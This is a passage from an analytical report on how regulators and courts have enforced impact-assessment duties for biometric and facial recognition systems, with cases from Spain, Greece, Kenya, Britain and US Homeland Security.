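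The Greek case involved asylum seekers, who had much less ability to object. The migration ministry ran two systems at its camps on the Aegean islands. Centaur combined cameras with software that looks for suspicious behaviour, and Hyperion controlled entry and exit using fingerprints. In April 2024, after complaints from civil society groups, the Greek regulator fined the ministry €175,000 for inadequate assessments and for failing to cooperate with the investigation. It gave the ministry three months to comply with the law but let the systems keep running in the meantime.

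In March 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, found that the Home Office's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for GPS tagging had not properly assessed how intrusive the tagging was, or how it might affect people who were already vulnerable. From June 2022 to December 2023 the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, fitted GPS ankle tags to up to 600 people who had arrived in the country by irregular routes and were on immigration bail. A tag records its wearer's location all day, so the data can reveal where someone worships, sees a doctor or meets a lawyer. Privacy International complained in 2022.

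The pilot had ended by then, so the ICO could not stop the tagging. It ordered the Home Office to improve its rules and privacy information for the location data it still held, and warned that any new tagging on the same basis would break the law. It did not fine the Home Office. Chelmer Valley High School received only a reprimand that July. British police use of facial recognition has developed separately since 2020, when the Court of Appeal faulted a Welsh force's assessment in the *Bridges* case.

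Sanctions depended heavily on the country. The Swedish school was fined for a weak assessment after a three-week trial with 22 pupils, while Chelmer Valley, which had written no assessment, was not fined. This is partly because the ICO prefers to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them. It reasonably argues that fining a school or a ministry takes money from the people the law is meant to protect. But the approach leaves public bodies with little to fear except embarrassment and, occasionally, an order.

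### Kenya's courts and the missing assessment

Kenyan judges have gone further than most European regulators by treating a missing assessment as enough to make a project unlawful. Section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019, modelled on Article 35 of the GDPR, requires an assessment before high-risk processing.

The first ruling concerned Huduma Namba, a national identity scheme in Kenya. In spring 2019 the government collected fingerprints, photographs and other details from nearly 38 million people to give each of them a single identity number. It began issuing cards in November 2020 without having carried out an impact assessment. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law organisation, went to the High Court with the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai.

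In October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah held that the Act applied to data the government had collected for the scheme several months before the Act came into force, rejecting the government's strong argument on timing. He quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered the state to carry out an assessment first. The government still had the fingerprints of most adults in the country, so an assessment could examine only what to do with them.

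The second ruling dealt with a private company, the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb to prove that each was a unique human. In Kenya it offered them tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $50 at the time), and large crowds queued when it launched publicly in July 2023. The government suspended the scanning within days.

The Katiba Institute sued again, and in May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that the collection of biometric data was unlawful because the companies behind Worldcoin had not carried out an adequate impact assessment and because consent given in return for money was not free. She ordered the companies to delete the data within seven days, under the supervision of the country's data commissioner, and banned further collection without an assessment and valid consent.

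The deletion order goes further than the suspension in the Aena case because it removes the scans that the company behind Worldcoin gained by starting early. If the company could have kept them and written the assessment later, it would have lost only time. The order does not necessarily cover what the company learned from the data, such as how to improve its recognition software.

The United States has reached a similar result without any general duty to write a DPIA. The law firm Fox Rothschild, which advises American companies on the Aena decision, points to the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC treated Rite Aid's failure to assess and limit the risks, including wrong matches, as an unfair practice. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for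 security for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms built from them.

### Late decisions about systems that had often stopped

The cases have little in common except that the regulator or court ruled after the system was first used. The table shows how long each system had been in use by then, or how long ago it had first been used.

| Case | From first use to ruling | State of the assessment | Outcome | Was the system still running? |
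|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish school | Under a year | Written, but did not weigh the intrusion | Fine of 200,000 kronor | No, the trial was over |
| Mercadona | About a year | Written, but left out employees | €2.52 million for several breaches | No |
| Aena | Six years and seven months | Several versions, weak on necessity | €10,043,002 and suspension | No, stopped in June 2024 |
| FC Barcelona | About two years | Written, 14 of 17 risks low | €500,000 | The campaign ran in 2023 |
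| Greek ministry | Over two years | Incomplete | €175,000 and three months to comply | Yes |
| Home Office | 21 months | Written, but weak on intrusion | Order and warning | Tagging had ended, but the data remained |
| Chelmer Valley | 16 months | None | Reprimand | Apparently yes |
| Huduma Namba | Two and a half years | None | Court quashed the issue of cards | Yes |
| Worldcoin | 21 months from public launch | None adequate | Deletion, and a ban until assessed | No, suspended in August 2023 |

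No organisation in the table had to stop before it first used its system. The AEPD came closest to intervening early when it replied to Aena's two consultations, but Aena went ahead after both. This is partly because the breach is starting to process data without a proper assessment, so there is usually nothing to punish until the system is running.

At least five of the nine systems had stopped by the time of the ruling. Enforcement may still have had an effect, because an investigation or a public complaint may have persuaded the operator to stop. Aena faced a regulator's questions and a critical EU opinion, and the Kenyan government suspended Worldcoin long before the court ruled. Formal sanctions mostly determined whether a system could resume, and on what terms.

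Suspensions and deletion orders enforce a prior assessment requirement better than fines do. A company can treat a fine as a project cost, but it cannot use a system while a suspension is in force. A suspension also restores the assessment's original purpose, because the operator must finish it before processing resumes. However, the operator still owns the cameras and software, so the second assessment starts under the same commercial pressure as the first.

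Most of the organisations in the table had written some form of assessment. Regulators have moved from checking whether an assessment exists to checking whether it justifies the project, most clearly in the Spanish cases of 2025. The change has been uneven, since the Swedish authority was already examining the quality of an assessment in 2019 and Chelmer Valley had none in 2023.

Judging the quality of an assessment is harder than checking whether one exists. An inspector can discover in an afternoon that a school has no DPIA, whereas the AEPD needed more than 90 pages to explain why Aena's DPIAs were inadequate. The result is also less predictable for controllers, which have some reason to complain if they learn only after several years that their analysis of the alternatives was not thorough enough.

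No one in these cases was sanctioned for developing a general face recognition capability. Aena worked with the technology firms Atos and Idemia, but only Aena was fined. Worldcoin's builders did face a court, because they also collected the scans, as Clearview collected its photographs. The enforcement record therefore supports the view that the GDPR's wording leaves a gap for companies that only sell the software.

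### Counting the fines

It is hard to say how much Article 35 has cost offenders. Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* ranks Aena's fine 43rd among 3,042 under the GDPR. The site, run by the law firm CMS, files each fine under a type of violation. It lists Aena's under non-compliance with general data processing principles and LaLiga's under insufficient security measures, although Article 35 is the only provision it quotes for either, so a search by type of violation would find neither among fines for poor assessments.

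Searching by article can overstate the fines for missing or inadequate assessments. Mercadona's decision cites Article 35 and several other provisions, so a simple total would count the full €2.52 million fine, although the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) accounted for only €50,000 before the discount. The tracker's summary also describes Aena as having failed to carry out an assessment, which obscures whether the assessment was missing or inadequate.

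The fines for Article 35 alone are easier to interpret. The four Spanish ones, on Aena, LaLiga, FC Barcelona and GSMA, total €11.74 million, about 86 percent of it from Aena, and all involved biometric identification. *Informe de Sanciones en RGPD* (2026), by the Spanish information security association ISMS Forum, puts all GDPR fines at more than €7.1 billion before any appeals or reductions, so these four make up less than 0.2 percent of the total.

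The Aena case also distorts Spain's average fine. BDO's *AEPD 2025*, a consultancy's summary, counts 325 cases that ended in a fine in 2025, with an average fine of nearly €148,000. Without Aena, the average would be about €117,000.

Inadequate assessments are more common than the small number of fines suggests. *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (Dewitte, 2024) reviewed 177 decisions by regulators and courts in 24 countries, from the start of the GDPR to the end of 2023. The decisions concerned Article 25, the duty of data protection by design, which Dewitte reads together with Article 35. The most common failing was a missing or insufficient risk assessment. The cases included Instagram, which had exposed children's contact details when they switched to business accounts, and a Polish waste company that printed a list of the addresses of people in quarantine.

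Dewitte's sample does not show how common the problem is among organisations that no regulator has examined. He chose decisions that discuss data protection by design, which regulators are more likely to discuss when a controller has planned badly. The review is better evidence of what regulators criticise than of how most controllers behave.

### Projects and breaches that never reach the lists

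Regulators usually investigate only after someone complains. In 2024 the AEPD received 18,855 complaints and began only 42 actions on its own initiative, according to CMS. Fundación Éticas brought Aena to the regulator's attention, Privacy International did the same with the Home Office, and the Katiba Institute took both Kenyan projects to court. People are much more likely to notice and complain about an airport kiosk that photographs faces than about a company that quietly searches stored footage or uses an AI agent to identify anonymous critics. The record is therefore probably most incomplete for breaches involving covert surveillance.

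Lists of fines also leave out many public bodies. Spanish regulators can declare that a public authority has broken the law and order it to change, but they cannot fine it. Aena could be fined because it is a company, but a Spanish ministry running the same system could not have been. These lists also omit the ICO's reprimand of Chelmer Valley and its order against the Home Office.

Lists of fines cannot include the cases where the DPIA requirement worked. A company that writes an honest DPIA, finds that ordinary boarding passes work well enough and drops its plan has no reason to tell anyone. Even changes made under pressure can be hard to see. One employer facing a complaint about fingerprint and facial clocking-in told the AEPD that it had replaced both with cards. According to a separate AEPD file, another organisation wrote a DPIA for its facial clocking-in system after the regulator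 issued new guidance. Neither event would add to a table of fines, although the first changed how employees clocked in each day.

The number of fines is a poor measure of whether the assessment duty works, since a fall in fines could mean that controllers are behaving better or that regulators are overstretched. There is some evidence for the second explanation in Spain. BDO reports that the share of cases resolved by the AEPD, the Spanish data protection agency, fell from 96 to 76 percent in 2025, and that its formal proceedings took 45 percent longer. The agency attributed this to a lack of new posts for inspectors.

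## What happened to British police facial recognition after a court faulted its assessment?

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) was deficient. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the case after the force's cameras covered him twice, near shops in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. Each time the force compared passers-by with a watchlist of several hundred people and deleted the facial templates of everyone who did not match. In 2019 a lower court had found both the force's use of the technology and its DPIA lawful.

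### Why the assessment failed

The Court of Appeal upheld three of Bridges's five complaints. The most important was that the law and the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. One watchlist category covered people about whom the force wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anyone.

The ruling on the DPIA followed from the court's finding that the existing rules left officers too much discretion for the intrusion to be lawful. Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires a police DPIA to assess the risks to people's rights and set out measures to address them. The force's DPIA had discussed privacy but assumed that the existing rules kept the intrusion within the law, so it misjudged the risk and offered no remedy for the excessive discretion. The ruling did not depend on how the force had treated alternatives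 or error rates, so a force could fix the defect largely by tightening its policy and describing the new policy in a new DPIA.

The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, though the court had no evidence that it was. The supplier would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from checking.

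Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought that the scans had affected him very little, and that a slight effect on one person does not carry more weight because thousands of others experience it too. That may be a reasonable way to decide one man's claim, but a DPIA is supposed to consider everyone the project affects. The court therefore left open whether scanning a whole crowd for a few wanted people is justified, and no later British judgment has required the police to answer that question in a DPIA.

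The court declared South Wales Police's use of facial recognition unlawful but did not ban the technology. The force did not appeal, and its chief constable said it could work with the judgment.

### What changed on the street and what changed on paper

Forces have since narrowed their watchlists, at least formally. In 2022 the College of Policing issued national guidance on whom forces may look for and where. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written for Essex Police, describes a typical policy. The force draws up a new list for each deployment, and an authorising officer approves it. The list may include people wanted by the courts, people suspected of an offence, people who would breach bail or a court order by being there, missing people at increased risk, and people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others, a category that can still be interpreted broadly.

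Practice has been looser than these rules suggest. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reports that in December 2023 senior officers from South Wales and from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) told a House of Lords committee that their forces chose images by the type of crime attached to a person's photograph, without assessing the threat each person posed.

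The equality ruling had the clearest practical effect. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory tested the NEC software that South Wales Police and the Met both used, and found that it treated demographic groups evenly at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Before that, forces had little independent evidence for choosing a threshold.

False alerts have fallen sharply. By its own figures, South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, and 2,297 of them were wrong. In 2025 a chief superintendent told Computer Weekly that the force had had no false alerts for several years. The judgment explains only part of the drop, because the force had installed a better algorithm before the case reached the Court of Appeal.

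| What the court objected to | What forces changed in operation | What they changed on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Too much discretion over whom to list and where to deploy | Watchlist categories, a new list and a senior officer's approval for each deployment | National guidance and published policies |
| No check for bias | Independent tests, and thresholds based on the results | Equality impact assessments |
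| A DPIA that misjudged the risk | Nothing that can be traced to the DPIA alone | New DPIAs, with consultation and a data protection officer's oversight |

The new DPIAs are long, but much of their text is about law. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* for retrospective searches has about four pages on the principal impacts of the technology and about thirteen on compliance with data protection and privacy law. Page counts are weak evidence, but Clarke excluded checks of legal compliance from his definition of an impact assessment, and a force that has lost in court has an obvious reason to write its assessments to withstand another legal challenge.

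### What the regulator's audits test

The ICO (2019) had investigated the South Wales and Met trials before the appeal, and it intervened in the case on Bridges's side. It did not formally audit a force's facial recognition until 2025. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave both forces its top grade, "high" assurance, for retrospective searches and gave South Wales the same grade for live use. It made 17 recommendations, 6 on live and 11 on retrospective use, none of them "urgent".

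The forces agreed to the audit and its scope, although the ICO has the power to impose one. The auditors read selected policies, interviewed selected staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the software. They graded each control, such as whether the force can show where its watchlist images came from. For live use, 80 percent of the controls received the top grade, against 64 percent for retrospective use. The published list of improvements is mostly about keeping retention periods consistent across documents, reviewing policies on time and recording which version is current.

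The ICO found that South Wales Police had a procedure for DPIAs, consulted the appropriate people and gave its data protection officer oversight. This is an improvement on 2020. But the grade measures how reliably a force follows its processes, so a force can score well and still reach a poor conclusion about whether to scan a high street.

Computer Weekly made this criticism at the time. The ICO had included necessity and proportionality in the audit's scope, and a deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, praised the formal process for considering them before each live deployment. But the published summary does not explain how officers weigh the two or apply them to watchlists, and the ICO did not answer the magazine's questions about this. The auditors may well have examined the reasoning closely, but outsiders cannot tell, so the rating is a weak substitute for reasoning the public can check.

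The ICO (2025) said the result was not a green light for other forces, and later audits were less favourable. *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* (Biometric Update) reports that Essex received "high" assurance for retrospective use but "reasonable", one grade lower, for live use. Leicestershire received "reasonable" for retrospective searches, the only kind it ran. By August 2026 the ICO had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Keaney said compliance was inconsistent and significant improvements were still needed (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

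In November 2026 the ICO's audit of the Met produced 29 recommendations, three of them urgent, a label the ICO uses for clear and immediate risks to an organisation's ability to comply with the law. The ICO warns against comparing audits because it tailors the scope of each one, but an urgent recommendation indicates a serious problem in any audit. The Met has used live facial recognition since 2016, longer than any other British force.

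Police inspectors who looked at investigators' behaviour found problems that a review of procedures could easily miss. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that some investigators did not know a retrospective match is only a lead that needs further enquiries before an arrest. Others uploaded blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

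The equality ruling seems to have affected retrospective searches late, if at all. In December 2025 the Home Office disclosed that the algorithm used to search the Police National Database was, in some circumstances, more likely to return wrong candidates from certain demographic groups. This was more than five years after the court had told one force to check for that kind of problem. The following March, the ICO was still telling all forces to test routinely for bias, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

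### Why Essex Police switched its cameras off

Essex Police is the best test of whether other forces had learned from *Bridges*, because it bought its system from the Israeli company Corsight in 2024, four years after the judgment. It began using the software that August, with an equality impact assessment already written.

Essex Police completed that assessment on time, but it was badly flawed. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained it under freedom of information law, and Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that experts called it incoherent. The force relied on tests of other companies' algorithms as evidence that its own software, made by Corsight, was fair. According to Biometric Update, the force said it would set the match threshold at 0.6 or above, but that figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's product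 and did not apply to Corsight's scale.

The current version is much better, but it has weaknesses. Superintendent Jennings, who signs it as author and owner, is also the officer who authorises deployments. The assessment reproduces US government test results provided by the supplier, in which the software wrongly matched Black women at a rate of 0.0011 and white women at 0.0005. Jennings presents the gap as just 6 in 10,000 comparisons, the smallest of any algorithm tested. An assessment of discrimination should also state that, by the same figures, the software wrongly matched Black women more than twice as often as white women.

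Essex Police had meanwhile commissioned two independent studies. In one, Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the force's cameras in February 2025, and the software recognised 50.7 percent of those on a watchlist at the operating threshold of 55. The other, by the National Physical Laboratory, found a rate of 89 percent at the same threshold.

The gap may come from the different test conditions rather than an error by either team. Cambridge tested the force's own cameras in something close to a live deployment, while the laboratory used a fixed set of footage to compare suppliers fairly. Even within that footage, the rate ranged from 84 percent at one London site to 93 percent at another.

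Results from live use suggest that the Cambridge figure is closer to how the software performs on the street. By February 2026 the force had counted 2,586,230 faces, 350 correct alerts, 4 false alerts and 120 arrests. At the laboratory's false alert rate for a watchlist of 1,800, roughly the length Essex uses, that many faces would have produced about 45 false alerts. The software apparently alerts less often on the street, whether or not a person is on the watchlist, though part of the difference may arise because the same person can pass a camera several times and be counted each time. If the Cambridge rate held in live use, the cameras also missed about 340 people the force was looking for.

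Both studies found that the software recognised Black people on the watchlist more often than white people. In the Cambridge study the difference was about 10 in every 100 and statistically significant. The laboratory found rates of 94 percent for Black men and 86 percent for white men, a difference it did not consider significant. Neither team found a significant difference in false alerts at the operating threshold.

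Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) stresses this last result because the national worry has been about police stopping innocent people. The other disparity still matters because, as Cambridge team criminologist Matt Bland pointed out, an offender walking past the cameras is more likely to be caught if he is Black. The force also relies too heavily on the laboratory's finding of no statistically significant difference. With 401 volunteers divided into groups, a significance test could easily miss a real gap of eight points, and both studies found a gap in the same direction.

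### What changed before the cameras came back

Essex Police stopped live deployments on 26 August 2025, and its documents give different reasons. Jennings first attributes the pause to three false alerts in nine days, while the force's later account and its spokesperson cite the Cambridge findings. Biometric Update, reporting a company announcement, mentions the ICO's audit, but the auditors did not arrive until November. None of these accounts gives a DPIA as the reason.

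After a false alert in October 2024, caused by a thumbnail-sized photograph on the watchlist, the supplier reconfigured the software to refuse such images, but on 18 August 2025 the software accepted one. The false match on 23 August scored 55.19, barely over the threshold, and the photograph did look like the person officers stopped. The false match on 26 August scored 75.46 and used a good-quality side view of a missing child, so no sensible threshold would have prevented it.

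Before resuming in April 2026, the force changed several things:

- The cameras now wait until a passing face is 60 pixels across, up from 50, and the system rejects watchlist photographs in which the face is smaller than 100 pixels.
- Corsight updated its algorithm, and says that this reduced the racial disparity.
- The force now reviews alerts and their outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity.
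- It revised its policy.

The threshold stayed at 55. The Cambridge team had suggested the force could safely lower it, but the police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against going below 50 or above 55, and thought the gain from moving to 51 might not justify the extra false alarms. Keeping 55 looks sound on this evidence. The evidence for the new algorithm is weaker. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, before the pause, so both studies seem to describe an older version, and the main evidence that the disparity has shrunk is the supplier's assurance. That is uncomfortably close to the position the court criticised in 2020.

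In its first 353,000 scans after the restart, the system led to 57 arrests and no false matches, according to Corsight's announcement. That is about three times as many arrests per face scanned as before. Better image rules may explain the increase, or the force may have chosen its locations and watchlists more carefully.

Big Brother Watch complains that Essex Police deployed a system it had not tested, and that the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people by the time of the pause. The complaint is largely fair. The force had tried the system on its own officers in July 2024, but the first independent study it commissioned took place six months after the first deployment, and the pause came six months after that. However, the force published unfavourable results and switched the cameras off without being ordered to. Police forces seldom do that with a popular tool, and Essex most likely did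 so because of the duty to check for bias, as *Bridges* interpreted it.

### An assessment of software that does not need faces

The Met has also written a DPIA for a pilot of Foundry, a system from the US company Palantir that combines an organisation's separate records so that staff can search and analyse them. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found gaps in the DPIA concerning surveillance, transparency and staff consultation.

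Foundry is a useful comparison because software of this kind can reveal a lot about a person without a camera or a biometric template. The watchlist rules and laboratory tests that followed *Bridges* do not help, since Foundry has no watchlist threshold to test. The DPIA alone has to explain which records the Met may combine and what it may infer from them. Foundry is therefore a harder test of whether police have learned to write DPIAs, and the reported gaps are discouraging.

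### The government's plan for a statutory framework

For years the Home Office maintained that existing law was comprehensive enough for police facial recognition. In December 2025 it conceded that the rules were a patchwork that gave the police too little confidence to use the technology at much greater scale and did not reliably reassure the public. On 4 November 2026, the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) that it would legislate.

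The new law is to cover the use of biometric and similar technologies by the police and other public bodies, and give them specific powers and obligations. A single independent body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, with powers to enforce standards. In the consultation, the Home Office proposed merging the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner with the Forensic Science Regulator. The ICO would presumably keep its data protection role.

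The plan does not yet specify who would have to be satisfied with a new system before a police force first uses it. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be and who would decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable. He also asked which safeguards would go into the act and which into a code of practice.

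Those answers matter more for prior assessment than the creation of the new body. If the force itself decides, the DPIA remains a self-assessment with an extra auditor behind it. If the body has to approve each type of system first, Britain would have something close to a licence. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) notes that codes of practice usually cannot be enforced directly. A duty to assess that appeared only in a code would therefore be weak.

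The ICO also wants independent testing of new capabilities, and wants the government to check any permitted use against the "strictly necessary" standard before writing it into law. Without that check, once Parliament has listed live facial recognition in public places as a permitted use, a force could cite the list to show necessity and skip the comparison with less intrusive methods.

The expansion is going ahead before the law is in place. In January 2026, before the consultation had closed, the Home Office announced that it would increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. On 20 November, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), the Met said 100 of its officers were trialling handheld facial recognition on London's streets.

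### Better practice or legal cover?

There is fairly good evidence that the case has made the police behave better in the six years since the judgment. Forces have rules about who goes on a watchlist, laboratories test the software, false alerts in live use are rare, and Essex Police stopped when its results looked bad. Most of this came from the rulings on discretion and equality, however, and little from the ruling on the DPIA. Under the equality duty, forces faced a factual question that laboratory tests could answer, whereas the DPIA ruling mostly required them to improve a document.

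The rival reading is that the judgment showed the police what they needed to write down to carry on using the technology. In 2019 the ICO was investigating trials by two forces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* lists 14 forces in England and Wales known to have used live facial recognition. Safeguards have also become a legal defence. A man whom the Met's cameras had wrongly flagged and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy and lost. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that the court found clear, precise and effective safeguards in the policy, qualities the court in *Bridges* had found missing. After the 2025 audit, the South Wales chief superintendent likewise said his force was in a stronger position than ever to show that its use was proportionate.

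Most of these safeguards are real, even if they also provide legal cover. A policy that limits watchlists protects people even if a lawyer suggested it. Ministers of both main parties also wanted the technology, so the programme would probably have grown without the judgment, and with worse software settings. The second reading is still right that nobody had to decide whether to scan the crowd at all. The court, the auditors and the two Essex studies examined how to run the cameras lawfully, accurately and evenly. Whether to use them remained a matter for each force's own DPIA, and no British force appears to have announced that its DPIA persuaded it not to.

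## How have US federal agencies applied their own assessment rules?

US federal agencies have no regulator that can fine them for skipping a privacy impact assessment (PIA) or order them to switch a system off, whereas British police forces that use facial recognition answer to a data protection regulator as well as the courts. Under section 208 of the E-Government Act, an agency's own officials decide whether a system needs a PIA, write it and approve it.

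The best-documented test of this arrangement is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people in the street. The app belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the borders.

### Two stages at Homeland Security

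When a DHS agency proposes a system that handles personal information, its staff first fill in a privacy threshold analysis, a short internal form about what the system collects, from whom, and where the data go. Privacy officers use it to decide whether the agency must write or update a PIA, whether an existing PIA already covers the system, or whether none is needed. They also decide whether the agency must publish a system of records notice, which the Privacy Act of 1974 requires when an agency keeps records that it can look up by name or another personal identifier.

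DHS normally publishes the full PIA but not the threshold analysis. Relying on an existing PIA makes sense when an agency replaces a server. But it also allows officials to approve a new surveillance capability by classifying it as an existing one, and the public won't learn of the decision unless someone obtains the threshold analysis.

Some surveillance systems still go through the second stage. *DHS Clears Secret Service Use of Helix Platform* (Bennet 2026) reports that in August 2026 DHS cleared the Secret Service to use Helix, which combines video, facial recognition and number-plate data from cameras at protected sites. The approval apparently came through a full privacy impact assessment (PIA).

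### Late assessments at the FBI and in phone tracking

Agencies were missing their own deadlines long before Mobile Fortify. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the FBI's face searches. An FBI unit had been running searches for agents since 2011 and had access to about 411 million photographs, including driver's licence pictures from 16 states. The Justice Department did not approve a privacy impact assessment (PIA) for the unit until May 2015. GAO also found that the FBI had not measured how often its searches returned the wrong people. The department disputed the criticism about PIAs, saying that the FBI's practices protected privacy beyond what the law required. Even if they did, millions of drivers could not read the FBI's justification for searching their photographs.

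In 2023 the DHS inspector general found a similar failure at CBP, ICE and the Secret Service, which had bought access to commercial databases of people's phone locations without first getting an approved PIA. The inspector general blamed the agencies' weak controls and the DHS Privacy Office's failure to enforce its own rules. One CBP employee had used the data to track colleagues. When the inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved PIA, ICE refused, arguing that the data filled gaps in its investigations.

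That refusal is the clearest illustration of the weakness of self-assessment, because the agency could reject the obvious remedy its auditor proposed even after the auditor had found a breach of the law. Details of the tracking have continued to emerge through threshold analyses. heise online's *US border protection used online advertising data for mobile phone surveillance* describes one, obtained by the news site 404 Media, in which CBP confirmed that some of its location data came from the automated auctions that place adverts in apps.

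### How ICE approved Mobile Fortify

When an ICE officer photographs someone's face with CBP's app, the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which was built to check people entering and leaving the country. If that finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search those instead. A match can return information including a name, date of birth, family relationships and possible citizenship status, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. The app also records where the scan took place. CBP keeps the photographs and prints for 15 years, even when the search finds nothing and the person is a US citizen.

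The ICE and CBP privacy offices jointly wrote the threshold analysis in February 2025, according to Reason's *Don't Want ICE To Scan Your Face* (2025). EPIC (2025) dates it 12 May, perhaps because a later version carries that date. The privacy officers found that the app was sensitive enough to require both a privacy impact assessment (PIA) and a system of records notice. They then decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", and ICE deployed the app on 20 May without writing a PIA for it.

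Biometric Update treats these findings as a contradiction, which is a little unfair, since the DHS process allows an existing PIA to meet the requirement. There is also a reasonable argument for relying on existing PIAs here, because Mobile Fortify can be seen as a new interface to old systems. CBP had published a PIA for its traveller service in 2018. ICE relied on another, from May 2019, for the database that holds its enforcement records, and that PIA also covered a mobile tool for taking fingerprints in the field. The app stores nothing on the phone, and the privacy officers cited immigration statutes as authority for identifying people. Requiring a new assessment whenever an agency connects two systems it has already assessed would produce a lot of repetitive paperwork.

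The argument fails because of whose faces the app scans. EPIC and 24 other groups pointed out in November 2025 that the 2019 PIA deals with people under investigation or subject to removal, whom ICE already knows about. ICE had told its officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know, according to a leaked email quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Launches New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. The privacy officers wrote that users could collect information from people regardless of citizenship or immigration status. The old assessments had little reason to consider a citizen scanned on a Chicago pavement, who is neither a traveller at a border nor someone ICE was looking for.

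A new PIA would also have had to address misidentification. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, but 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different wrong names for the same detained woman. A 2023 DHS directive barred officials from using facial recognition as the sole basis for enforcement action, and EPIC asked the department whether the directive still applied. The risk of a false match also grows with the number of faces searched, and Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. Officers also take their photos on the street, without the controlled lighting of an airport desk.

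ICE again relied on only a threshold analysis when it extended the technology to local police, through an app it launched in September 2025 for officers who have agreed to do immigration work. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported from that document that more than a thousand agencies might receive the app. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union called the analysis "embarrassingly cursory", partly because it ignored the harm that untrained officers could do with false matches. Some local forces had access by June 2026, according to Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

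### The White House deadline

ICE had a second occasion to assess the app under a separate rule for AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an AI impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must also arrange an independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, a way to appeal and a way for users to give feedback.

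This is broader than a PIA because it covers whether the system works and what it does to people, as well as how the agency handles their data. The memo dropped a useful requirement from a 2024 predecessor, which explicitly told agencies to assess differences in performance between demographic groups, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes.

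Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. The memo required them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact system that still lacked the safeguards after that date. As written, this was stronger than section 208, which sets no date for shutting down a system that an agency has failed to assess.

However, the agency decides which of its systems count as high-impact. The memo presumes that many law enforcement and biometric uses do, but officials can decide otherwise. DHS's January 2026 inventory of its AI systems listed 51 active uses as high-impact and removed 46 others from the category, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, Palantir software that extracts addresses from records to help officers find people to arrest. DHS reasoned that the software only supplies addresses and that officers check the leads before acting.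 Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, rejects this defence because software can shape the judgement of the person who reviews its output. The definition of high-impact leaves room for DHS's reading, but an address determines which home officers go to, and a mistake could seriously affect the people who live there.

DHS classified Mobile Fortify as high-impact. In January 2026, eight months after officers began using it, ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* listed every safeguard as in progress, including the testing that ICE should have finished before deployment. ICE wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the impact assessment. It also stated that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching models, which CBP runs using technology from the Japanese company NEC.

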